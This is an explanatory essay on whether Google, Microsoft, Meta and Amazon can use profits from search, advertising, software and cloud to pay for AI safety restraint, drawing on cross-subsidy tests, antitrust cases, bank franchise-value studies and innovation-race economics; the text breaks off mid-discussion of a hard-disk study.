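# Can Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pay for AI restraint out of their other profits?

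## Which profits pay for AI, and what restraint means

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the largest developers and sellers of artificial intelligence (AI), and all four were rich before they worked on it. Google sold advertising beside its search results, Meta sold it on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft licensed Windows and Office. Amazon ran an online shop and later added a cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other firms. Profits from these older "core" businesses helped to pay for research laboratories, chips and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have no such business and have relied heavily on investors.

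That difference has led to an argument about safety. Care costs money because a company may test a model for longer than its rivals do, hold back a product, or build more slowly. In a competitive market, a firm that does this alone can lose customers to the firms that don't, and then lose investors too. A company with large profits from elsewhere seems less exposed, because it could absorb the loss. Whether these four could and would do so depends on their accounts, their markets and the people who run them. It also depends on what it means for one business to pay for another, and on what a company gives up when it holds back.

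### When one business pays for another

A cross-subsidy exists when a company uses the profits of one activity to cover the shortfall of another. The economist Gerald Faulhaber published the standard definition in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises. Regulators have applied it to postal companies, for example, out of concern that profits from a protected letter monopoly pay for services that compete with private carriers.

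The definition of cross-subsidy has two parts. The incremental cost test identifies the business that receives the money, and the stand-alone cost test identifies the business that pays it. The Australian competition regulator (ACCC) uses the tests this way in *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*. According to *Funding Universal Services* (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, 2019), a service passes the incremental cost test if its revenue at least equals the total cost that would be saved by not producing it. Under the stand-alone cost test, a service may be a source of subsidy if it earns more than it would cost to provide on its own.

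Suppose a search company costs $60 billion a year to run, and adding a chatbot raises that to $90 billion. The chatbot's incremental cost is $30 billion. If the chatbot brings in $25 billion, it fails the test, and search covers the other $5 billion. If it brings in $35 billion, search doesn't subsidize it. A company can therefore earn large profits in one business and spend heavily on another without any cross-subsidy between them.

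Now suppose that $20 billion of the chatbot's cost is for training its underlying model, and that the company launches a coding tool on the same model. The tool costs another $5 billion to run and earns $8 billion, so it passes the test. The chatbot still earns $25 billion and now passes too, because dropping it would save only $10 billion; the coding tool would still need the model. But dropping both would save $35 billion and lose $33 billion, so the two products together don't cover their incremental cost, even though each covers its own. This is why, as Haller and colleagues note, the test formally applies to every possible group of services as well as to each service. This step is easy to forget. Thirty years after the original article, Faulhaber (2005) was still correcting common errors in the use of both tests in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*.

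AI's costs and revenue are hard to separate from those of the companies' other businesses. The same chips can train a model, answer search queries and serve cloud customers, and the same engineers and data can support all three. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Alphabet's AI investments were "redefining what's possible across every part of our business". A chief executive has good reason to say this, but if it is even partly true, some of what Google's AI earns is reported as search revenue, and an outsider cannot work out how much.

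An AI service could also fail the test in 2026 but pass it over its lifetime, because a data centre that opens this year should earn money for years. Investors would call the early losses an investment, but an investment is hard to tell from a subsidy until the revenue arrives or fails to.

### Where the profits and the AI costs appear

US-listed companies report their results by segment, and none of these four has a segment for AI alone.

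Alphabet's operating income, which is profit before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments, was $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion of that, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier. The remaining $29.46 billion combines the profit of Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and Android, with the results of smaller ventures and a line called "Alphabet-level activities". Those other items usually lose money, so Google Services probably earned more than that.

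Since 2023, Alphabet has used the Alphabet-level line for the shared cost of developing general AI models at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, along with various head-office costs. It charges the cost of running the finished models to Google Services when AI helps to answer a search query, and to Google Cloud when an outside business rents the model. The total cost of Gemini, Google's family of models, is therefore spread across all three, and Alphabet does not publish Gemini's share of each.

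Meta has two segments: Family of Apps, which contains Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and makes its money from advertising, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. According to investingLive's *Meta delivered another solid quarter, topping revenue and profit expectations* (2025), Family of Apps made a profit of $24.97 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Reality Labs lost $4.43 billion on revenue of $470 million. Reality Labs' costs were about ten times its revenue, so it would fail Faulhaber's test for that quarter under almost any division of shared costs, which makes it clear that Family of Apps was subsidizing it.

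Meta does not report a separate profit or loss for its AI. In its outlook for 2026, it expected Family of Apps to drive the growth in expenses and Reality Labs' losses to stay about the same. The only reason it gave for higher capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) was to support both its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its core business. Most of the cost of Meta's AI therefore seems to fall within Family of Apps, the segment that sells the advertisements, where it reduces a very large profit instead of appearing as a loss.

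In July 2026, Microsoft replaced its three reporting segments with two, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting* quotes chief executive Satya Nadella presenting the change as a gain in transparency. It is in one respect, because Microsoft now gives the revenue of Azure, its cloud platform, in dollars every quarter, though The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the company narrowed what counts as Azure at the same time. Azure's revenue for the September quarter was $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

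However, the new layout makes it harder to see who pays for AI. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release puts $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue under Agents and Infra. According to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*, that segment holds Azure, the Microsoft 365 cloud products, productivity and server licences, and AI products for businesses. The old layout separated office software, which has made money for decades, from the data centres that run AI, but the new one puts them in the same segment.

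AWS, Amazon's most profitable segment, itself sells AI, including through Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Amazon is therefore a poor fit for the simple picture of an old business funding a new one. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion. AWS earned $17.8 billion of that on less than a quarter of the company's sales, and the two retail segments, North America and International, which include advertising, earned the other $10.3 billion. The AWS figure doesn't show whether ordinary storage and computing are supporting AI or AI already covers its own costs.

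Operating income can also overstate the cash a company can spare, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life while the company pays at the start. This is how Amazon could report its highest operating margin ever even though its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative. Operating income also leaves out gains and losses on stakes in independent labs, such as the $9.5 billion pre-tax gain that Amazon booked on Anthropic in one quarter of 2025.

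Spending on safety is even harder to find, because the companies don't report it separately in any of these segments. Alphabet told investors on a call about AI responsibility that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI". That may be true, but if the work is spread across everyone's job, outsiders can't add up its cost or compare it with the previous year's.

### Four kinds of restraint

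Restraint here means care beyond what law or profit requires. This excludes much of what companies call safety. In the same earnings release, Nadella listed "earning trust through agent safety and security" among the things that help Microsoft turn innovation into adoption. Safety work that wins customers pays for itself, so a poor company has as much reason to do it as a rich one. Restraint in this sense comes in four kinds, which draw on a company's money in quite different ways.

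Safety work uses up cash now, because the company pays people to test its models and gives them chips that could otherwise train a new model or serve customers. This work earns nothing directly, so by Faulhaber's test it receives a subsidy equal to its entire cost. But the money need not come from search or advertising. AWS keeps about 39 cents of every dollar of sales as operating income, and a cloud business with that margin could fund a lot of testing by itself.

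Delaying a release costs a company the revenue of the lost months, during which it still pays for its staff and data centres. The bigger danger is that customers settle with a rival. How serious this is depends on whether the company can win them back, and a core business can help with that through its existing users rather than its cash. ChatGPT caught Google unprepared in November 2022, yet by August 2026 ChatGPT and Google's rival product each had a billion monthly users. Ramzanali and Thayer, who want the courts to break Google up, attribute much of the recovery to Google's ability to put its AI in front of people who already used Search, Gmail and Maps. Google recovered from its late start, whatever the cause, but an independent lab could not count on doing the same.

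Declining a product means giving up one stream of income while the others continue. Amazon lists two cybersecurity models from OpenAI among its recent additions to Bedrock. If AWS had judged them too useful to attackers and refused to carry them, it would have lost its share of those sales, and possibly some customers who prefer to buy everything from one cloud. A single refusal would probably cost little for a company of Amazon's size, but a policy of refusing whatever rivals agree to sell would cost much more.

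Unlike other forms of restraint, slower development saves cash. A company that trains fewer models and builds fewer data centres spends less this year, so it doesn't need past profits to pay for slowing down. But it gives up income in later years, and perhaps its place among the leaders. It needs owners and managers who will accept less growth, and customers who will wait. Both are hard to arrange once a company has promised growth or sold capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has told investors to expect AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft has yet to deliver $677 billion of what it has sold under commercial contracts, so it cannot simply stop building the capacity it has promised.

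The claim that rich companies can afford caution is therefore strongest for safety staff and computing, and weakest for slower development, where spare cash is irrelevant.

### Which of the four are monopolists

Companies cannot spend all their profit on caution, because investors expect a normal return and will take their capital elsewhere if they do not get it. Economists call profit above that level "rent" and usually trace it to weak competition, which is why the word "monopoly" comes up so often in this debate. As a legal term, US courts have applied "monopoly" to fewer of these businesses than people do in everyday conversation.

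Google has lost three US monopoly cases since 2023. In December 2023 a California jury found, in a suit by the games company Epic, that Google held illegal monopolies in distributing Android apps and in billing for purchases inside them. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which still brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. Both sides have appealed, and they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia found that Google had also illegally monopolised the markets for the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space and for the exchanges that auction it. The court rejected the government's claim about a third market, for tools that advertisers use.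 None of the three cases established a monopoly in cloud computing or AI.

In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Windows matters much less to Microsoft now, and no court has made a similar finding about Azure or Microsoft 365. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Azure and AWS should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places extra duties on large platforms. Gatekeeper status does not require proof of a monopoly. Techzine and The Next Web reported that a final decision was due by the end of the year.

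Amazon's antitrust case has not yet gone to trial. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, sued in September 2023 together with a group of states. It alleges that Amazon has monopolies in two markets, online superstores and online marketplace services, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon, FTC debate central questions in antitrust case*. The agency says Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year; Amazon denies the allegations. A judge is scheduled to hear the case without a jury on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported that the two sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December. The trial may still be delayed, because Amazon and the FTC have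 argued over whether to keep the date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Neither of the two markets includes AWS, which earns most of Amazon's profit and sells its AI, so even a complete win for the FTC would concern only the shop.

Meta won the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that "personal social networking" is a market separate from social media in general, or that Meta has monopoly power today (Rosner and Jacobson, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*, 2025). The timing mattered because the judge held that a past monopoly would not have been enough, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. He also counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in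 Monopoly Case* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026 and was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case in October.

Yet three weeks before that ruling, Meta had reported that Family of Apps earned 49 cents of operating income on every dollar of revenue. Boasberg had to decide only whether the FTC had proved its case about a particular market. Judging how much of that income is economic rent would also require knowing how much capital it took to earn and how long it is likely to last.

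## The view that monopoly profits make restraint affordable

An old argument in economics and company law holds that a firm needs some market power before it can put social responsibility ahead of profit. Its proponents often cite the chapter on monopoly in Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that a seller in a competitive market has almost no power over the terms on which it trades and is "hardly visible as a separate entity", so it is hard to say that it owes society more than any law-abiding citizen does. A monopolist "is visible and has power", so it is easy to argue that it should use that power for more than its own gain. The law professor William Bratton made the point more bluntly in a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He wrote that managers under pure competition have no room to worry about social responsibility, while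 the managers of a monopoly have rents to spend and must decide who gets them.

Friedman raised the point in order to reject it. In the next sentence of the chapter, he warns that applying such a doctrine widely "would destroy a free society". He doubted that managers could know what the public interest required, and thought that spending shareholders' money on it amounted to a tax levied by unelected people. He also distrusted their motives. *The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Smith, 2024) traces this distrust to Adam Smith's warning about merchants who present their own interest as everyone's. Friedman believed that companies talked about social responsibility partly to win government protection from their competitors. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gives this as the reason monopoly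 and social responsibility share a chapter. Anyone who uses the argument to defend large companies adopts Friedman's view of who has discretion but omits his doubts about how they would use it.

### How rents can pay for an unprofitable purpose

Mark Roe's *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021) turns the observation into a theory. Roe, who teaches business law at Harvard, asks when a company can give in to pressure to serve an aim besides profit if doing so loses money. In his example, a steel mill spends $600 on raw material and $300 on labour for each ton, and investors need another $100 per ton to keep their capital in the business. In a competitive market a ton sells for $1,000, which leaves nothing to spend on other aims.

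If a good cause adds $50 to the cost of every ton, the mill can't charge $1,050, because its customers would buy from a rival at $1,000. It can't pay less for material or labour, because its suppliers and workers would go elsewhere. So its investors would get $50 a ton instead of the $100 they expected, and they would stop putting money in. The mill might carry on until its furnaces wear out, but it would shrink and eventually close.

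A monopolist with the same costs charges $1,120 and earns a rent of $120 a ton. After paying the extra $50, it still has $70 of that rent, and its suppliers, workers and investors all get the going rate. Its owners earn less than they might have, but still more than they could elsewhere, so the company can keep raising capital. It can therefore afford to give away only its rent, not its whole profit.

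Roe's theory doesn't depend on a monopoly that a court would recognise. Economists disagree about whether competition in the United States has weakened or whether large firms have won their markets through scale, networks and better products, but Roe argues that the answer makes no difference here. A company that beat its rivals fairly also earns rents and is free, for a time, of competitors who could punish it for a costly good deed. So Meta's victory over the FTC does little to weaken the argument. The time limit is a bigger problem, since a market in which one firm takes nearly everything can also pass quickly to another firm.

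Roe offers several reasons why a company might give up some of its monopoly profits. Executives have consciences, and staff may work less willingly for a company they are ashamed of. Politicians also notice large rents, and they can tax them, regulate them or break up the firm that earns them. A company may therefore sacrifice a third of its rent if that makes it more likely to keep the rest. A competitive firm has no rent to protect, so it lacks this reason to be generous. On this account, some apparent restraint would be a form of lobbying that pays for itself. The public might be just as safe, but only while the political threat lasted.

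Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money also has an answer. The usual defence of running companies for shareholders is that, under competition, pursuing profit serves everyone else as well. Roe thinks this defence is weaker for a monopolist, because a monopolist that maximises profit raises its price and sells less. Lund (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic View of Corporate Purpose*, extends this to economies where government fails to regulate the harm companies do to outsiders. If AI is such a case, Google's shareholders have a weaker claim to every dollar of search profit than a corner shop's owners have to every dollar of theirs.

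However, Roe's monopolist spends its rent in the market where it earned it. The four companies would have to move money from search, advertising or office software into AI, where they face strong rivals. Suppose the steel monopolist also makes aluminium in a competitive market, and extra care adds $50 to the cost of each ton of aluminium. It can keep selling aluminium at the market price and use its steel rent to cover the loss. With $120 of rent on each ton of steel, it can do this for up to 2.4 tons of aluminium per ton of steel before the whole company earns less than its investors could get elsewhere. Rents can therefore pay for care in a competitive business as long as that business is small enough relative to the core one.

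### Having more to lose

A profitable company might also be careful because it is afraid of losing its future profits. Economists call the value of those profits franchise value, or charter value in banking. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines it as the present value of the profits a firm can expect beyond all its costs, including the cost of capital.

They explain the idea with an imaginary bank that has little money of its own and poor prospects. It lends to a risky start-up. If the start-up repays the loan, the bank's owners do very well, and if it doesn't, they lose very little, because deposit insurance covers most of the losses. The depositors have no reason to object, since the government guarantees their savings. But if the start-up becomes the leader of its industry and a loyal customer, the bank can expect years of good profits. It would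 lose those profits if it failed, so its owners have a reason to stop gambling.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why federal deposit insurance, which had always rewarded risk-taking, worked well for most of fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a banking licence valuable, and that growing competition then reduced its value, so banks had less to lose.

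Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, according to the abstract of the 1988 working paper. He measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. He measured risk by the bank's capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses first, and by the interest it paid on large certificates of deposit. Deposit insurance didn't fully cover these certificates, so buyers demanded higher interest from a bank they thought might fail. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower rates on the certificates.

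The interest rates are better evidence, because Keeley's measures of franchise value and capital both include the market price of the bank's shares, which could be part of why they rise and fall together. More competition also didn't consistently lower franchise value. Furlong and Kwan (2006) note in *Sources of Bank Charter Value* that franchise values in Keeley's data tended to fall when states eased limits on branches within their borders, but did not clearly change when states eased limits on banks from other states.

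Demsetz and colleagues repeated the test on more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, using a broader measure of risk based on how much a company's share price moved from week to week. They controlled for each company's size and for income growth in the states where it operated. A company whose franchise was worth 5% of its assets had about 18% less risk than a similar company with no franchise value. But the average franchise value was only about 2% of assets, so few banks had close to that much to protect. The safer banks did as much risky lending as the others, and were safer because they held more capital and spread their loans more widely. An AI company with a lot to lose might likewise keep building the dangerous product while better protecting itself against the consequences.

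Later studies mostly support Keeley's finding. *Bank Risk Taking* finds that US banks with more power over depositors, which profit by paying them less than the market rate, take less credit risk. That advantage nearly vanished when the Federal Reserve's main rate fell to about zero, and much of the difference in risk disappeared after 2009. This is unusually good evidence that the extra profit made the banks cautious, because the profit and the caution faded together. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) isolated changes in competition that came from outside each bank. They found that more competition made banks substantially riskier and reduced their profits and franchise values.

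Some research on banks gives reasons to doubt this view. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Does more banking competition actually make our financial system safer* (2026) describes a rival theory in which competition lowers the interest on loans, so fewer borrowers default. In Stefan Arping's model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins lead banks to choose safer loans, although the banks still fail more often because they have less profit to absorb losses. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, find that franchise value, which a bank stands to lose if it fails, restrained risk-taking less in later years, even as franchise values rose. They connect this with higher capital and closer discipline from regulators and investors.

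Suppose launching an AI model would earn a company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. A small lab with $20 billion of future profits has an expected loss of $200 million, so it launches. A company with $1 trillion of future profits has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it waits. But if the disaster would cost the large company only a tenth of its future profits, because people would keep using its search engine, its expected loss falls to $1 billion and it launches too. Large future profits therefore encourage restraint only to the extent that an AI accident could destroy them, and the profits of a company with several strong businesses may be fairly safe.

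Franchise value gives a company a reason to prevent harm to other people only if that harm would also hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. It should therefore make a company careful about a chatbot that insults its users, since people know which company runs it. It gives the company much less reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or a catastrophe whose cost is many times what the company is worth.

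Companies without an older business can also have franchise value, because it depends on expected profits. Investors have valued the leading independent labs at hundreds of billions of dollars on expectations alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to lose as well. But their franchises depend almost entirely on keeping up in AI, whereas Microsoft could fall behind for a year and still sell Office.

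### Do companies with more slack behave better?

Slack means resources that a company can spend on aims other than profit while still surviving and raising capital. Researchers have looked for its effects by comparing companies' finances with their social responsibility scores.

Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves examined 469 large US companies in an influential early study, *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (1997). They used ratings from KLD, a research firm that scored companies on matters such as community relations, the environment, product quality and the treatment of employees. Companies that had been more profitable the year before had better scores, as the slack theory predicts. But companies with better scores were also more profitable the year after. Good conduct might have raised profits, or good managers might have produced both, so the study can't show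 that higher profits make companies behave more responsibly.

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman tried to separate cause from effect in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (2012). They used the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when high share prices let firms that had been short of capital raise it easily, for reasons that had little to do with their conduct. These firms' responsibility scores temporarily rose relative to those of firms that had never been short of capital. This is better evidence that money leads to responsible conduct, but weaker evidence that monopoly matters, because the firms got their financial slack from enthusiastic investors. By this reasoning, a well-funded independent lab also has slack while its investors remain enthusiastic.

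Roe also cites direct evidence on market power. Tamas Barko, Martijn Cremers and Luc Renneboog studied activist shareholders who pressed more than 600 companies on environmental and social questions between 2005 and 2014, and found that the activists succeeded more often at companies with larger market shares. Other studies found that bank employees and managers did better where banks faced little competition, and that wages in banking fell after deregulation. These results show that companies share their rents, though the banks shared them with their own staff.

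Two well-known studies found evidence against this view. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Caroline Flammer, 2015) examined large cuts in US import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, comparing changes in manufacturers that the cuts exposed to new foreign competition with changes in those that were unaffected. The exposed companies increased their social responsibility, apparently to stand out from foreign rivals. *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló, 2010) found better social ratings in less concentrated industries, and better ratings after imports increased. Firms in more competitive markets also polluted less, which is harder to dismiss as public relations.

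Both sets of findings can be true, because "responsibility" covers both conduct that attracts customers and conduct that doesn't. If customers notice good conduct and prefer it, competition pushes firms to provide more of it. If they can't see it or won't pay for it, a firm needs profits to spare to provide it. Roe accepts that both happen. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also found that ratings varied more among firms within competitive industries, as one would expect if some firms used good conduct to attract customers while others competed on price.

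For AI, this suggests that competition will improve the safety that buyers can check. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle payments will ask about security, and sellers will compete to reassure it. The bank has little reason to ask whether the seller delayed training its next model or kept enough researchers studying risks that may not appear for years. Buyers have similarly little reason to ask about most restraint, meaning care beyond what profit requires, so the evidence on slack is more relevant to it than Flammer's evidence on tariff cuts. KLD's ratings are still weak evidence about AI, since a company can give generously to charity and be reckless with a new technology.

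### What else managers do with slack

A company that can afford restraint can also afford many other things. The economist John Hicks warned in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He thought people with secure profits might work less hard to increase them.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for this behaviour in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers less to fear from unhappy shareholders. The laws applied to companies incorporated in those states, and many of their factories were in other states, so the two economists could compare factories in the same state whose owners had different degrees of protection. Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened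 fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell.

Those managers were protected from takeovers, which isn't the same as being protected from competitors. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied the same kind of law in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010) and found that operating performance fell significantly only at firms in uncompetitive industries, where wages and overhead costs also rose. Competition seems to have kept managers in other industries working hard even when shareholders couldn't.

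None of these studies measured safety, but they show that when nobody directs slack, some of it goes into pay, overheads and avoiding difficult decisions. Michael Jensen's work on free cash flow describes how managers also spend surplus cash on growth. Since slack can lead to higher wages, idleness or expansion as well as caution, we can't predict caution from slack alone.

Managers' preference for a quiet life could still lead to some restraint by accident. A manager who dislikes upheaval opens fewer factories, and might also delay a product that could embarrass the company, as Google did with the chatbots it withheld before ChatGPT appeared. The public would benefit from the delay whatever the motive. But the same manager might also avoid safety research that could turn up bad news, and would have no particular reason to keep waiting once delay became more uncomfortable than launching.

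If this objection is right, monopoly profits can still make restraint affordable, but they don't guarantee it. Someone still has to want the money spent on safety and have the power to insist on it. Barko and colleagues' findings fit that reading, because outsiders asked the companies they studied for something specific, and companies with larger market shares were more likely to agree.

### The argument applied to AI companies

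Few writers have applied the argument to AI companies. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, made a similar argument in *Zero to One* (2014), using Google as his example, though the book wasn't about AI. "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money," he wrote. He described Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", as partly branding and partly characteristic of a business successful enough to take ethics seriously without risking its existence. Thiel didn't test the claim, and he was writing to persuade founders that they should want a monopoly.

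Research on AI safety has mostly focused on the other half of the argument, how competition affects firms without protection from it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and proposed cooperation between companies as a remedy. Roe discusses a similar case in ordinary industries, where every firm bears the cost of a good cause. The cost then works like a tax, and no firm loses customers by paying it. Such cooperation would protect a lab with no profits as well as it would protect Google.

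*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. A team that knows it is well ahead can give up some speed to take precautions and still win. The model does not include profits from other businesses. Search or advertising profits could buy a company such a lead by paying for more chips and researchers than its rivals can afford, but the company would first have to spend that money on going faster.

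## The view that defending the core business forces a race

The profits that could pay for caution also give a company something to defend. If a rival's AI might take them away, the company has a reason to launch its own AI quickly, and the more its core business earns, the more it can lose by being late. On this view, Google hurries because it has search profits to protect.

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a monopolist has a stronger or weaker incentive than a newcomer to develop something new. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone else could develop it first.

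### Why a secure monopolist waits

Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a monopolist and an outside inventor would each gain from a cheaper way of making the same product. A monopolist that already earns a profit P and would earn a larger profit P′ with the new method gains only the difference, P′ − P. An outsider who licenses the method to a competitive industry has no existing profit to lose. If the method is so much cheaper that even a monopolist's price would fall below the old cost of production, the outsider can collect all of P′ in royalties, so its incentive is larger than the monopolist's by P.

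For smaller improvements, the outsider can't charge more per unit than the method saves, or producers would go back to the old method. Arrow showed that the outsider still gains more than a monopolist would, because a competitive industry sells more units and the outsider collects the saving on all of them. Jean Tirole later called the monopolist's weaker incentive the "replacement effect", according to *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation.

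A hypothetical search company expects $100 billion in future profits if nobody launches a chatbot. If it launches one itself, it expects $90 billion from the two products together, because some people will read the chatbot's answer instead of a page with advertisements. If no rival is likely to launch one, the company would lose $10 billion by launching, so it doesn't release its chatbot. A newcomer with no search profits to lose would launch the same chatbot if it expected any profit at all.

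Arrow was writing about cheaper production, but a chatbot is a new product. A company that sells both an old product and a new one can sometimes earn more from the pair than a newcomer could from the new one alone. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which this reverses Arrow's ranking, so that a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a newcomer who would have to compete with it, provided the new product is better than the old. If the search company could earn $110 billion by selling advertising around both products, it would launch even without a rival. Gilbert concludes that the newcomer's incentive is clearly stronger when the new product makes the old one obsolete, and in 2021 nobody could be sure whether chatbots would make search obsolete.

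Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own market. He said a firm whose lead didn't keep out other inventors was in a situation closer to competition than to monopoly. Google's managers could perhaps think of search as secure in Arrow's sense until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why a threatened monopolist hurries

In a 1982 model by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more gets it. Suppose that a rival could now launch a chatbot before the search company does. The rival would then earn $30 billion, and the search company would keep only $40 billion of its profits. The search company can no longer make $100 billion, because someone is going to launch. It would make $90 billion by launching first, so it would pay up to $50 billion to do so. The rival would pay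 no more than $30 billion.

The search company can outbid the rival because competition reduces total profit. One owner of both products earns $90 billion, while two competing owners earn $70 billion between them. That $20 billion difference is also the gap between the two bids. The search company would now pay a large sum to launch a product it would have preferred never to exist.

Gilbert lists the assumptions behind this result, and several of them fit AI badly. The biggest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must keep everyone else out, and the newcomer must have no other way into the market. No patent keeps companies out of chatbots. ChatGPT came first, but Google's product reached as many monthly users within four years.

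The model also assumes that the monopolist and the newcomer can't make a deal. Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that pre-emption depends on this assumption. If the winner can sell the patent, a newcomer who is better at research should win it and then sell it to the monopolist, and the two can share the monopoly profit. Something similar is possible in AI. Google is among the largest investors in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing, so, as Ramzanali and Thayer point out, Google gains even if Anthropic wins. In the example, a stake in the rival would leave the search company with more than $40 billion after losing, so the company would pay less to be first.

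Reinganum (1982) changed a different assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. In her model, spending more on research makes an early discovery more likely but never guarantees it. Suppose also that the chatbot would eliminate search, so that whoever launches first earns $90 billion and the other company gets nothing. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, both would now bid $90 billion. But when the date of discovery is uncertain, the search company keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, and its own success would end them, as would the rival's. The newcomer collects nothing while it waits, so it has more reason to bring the date forward, and Reinganum found that it spends more. In a later version with a series of inventions, each winner becomes the new incumbent and the challengers then outspend it.

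The company facing the worst threat does not necessarily hurry the most. The search company has more to lose when a chatbot would destroy search than when it would only damage it, but the newcomer also has more to win and no existing profits to enjoy in the meantime. If the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent may again try to pre-empt the newcomer, even in an uncertain race, and Gilbert gives cases in which it invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

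How close the race is also matters. In some of the models Gilbert surveys, companies compete hardest when they are about level. A company far enough ahead only has to stop the others from passing, which Gilbert compares to a sailing boat blocking the wind of the boats behind. In other models, the leader eases off because its past research will probably succeed anyway, and the follower spends more to catch up. In a 2012 chapter on competition and innovation, Carl Shapiro gave these differences less weight and argued that companies have more reason to innovate when doing so could win them profitable sales or save the ones they have. By that rule, ChatGPT should have made Google work harder whichever model is right.

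### Which force was stronger in hard disks

Few studies have measured the replacement effect and pre-emption in the same industry. Mitsuru Igami did so for hard disks, using the shift in desktop computers from 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s to 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Established makers of the larger drives were slower than newcomers to start making the smaller ones. The firms that made only the larger drives had disappeared by about 2000.

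Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on hard-disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. He estimated how readily buyers would switch between the old and new drive sizes, how much profit each kind of firm earned, and how much a firm had to spend to start making the new drives. He then simulated the industry without one of the forces. To remove the replacement effect, for example, he split each established firm in the simulation into two independent companies, one making the old drives and one free to develop the new ones without worrying about lost sales of the old.

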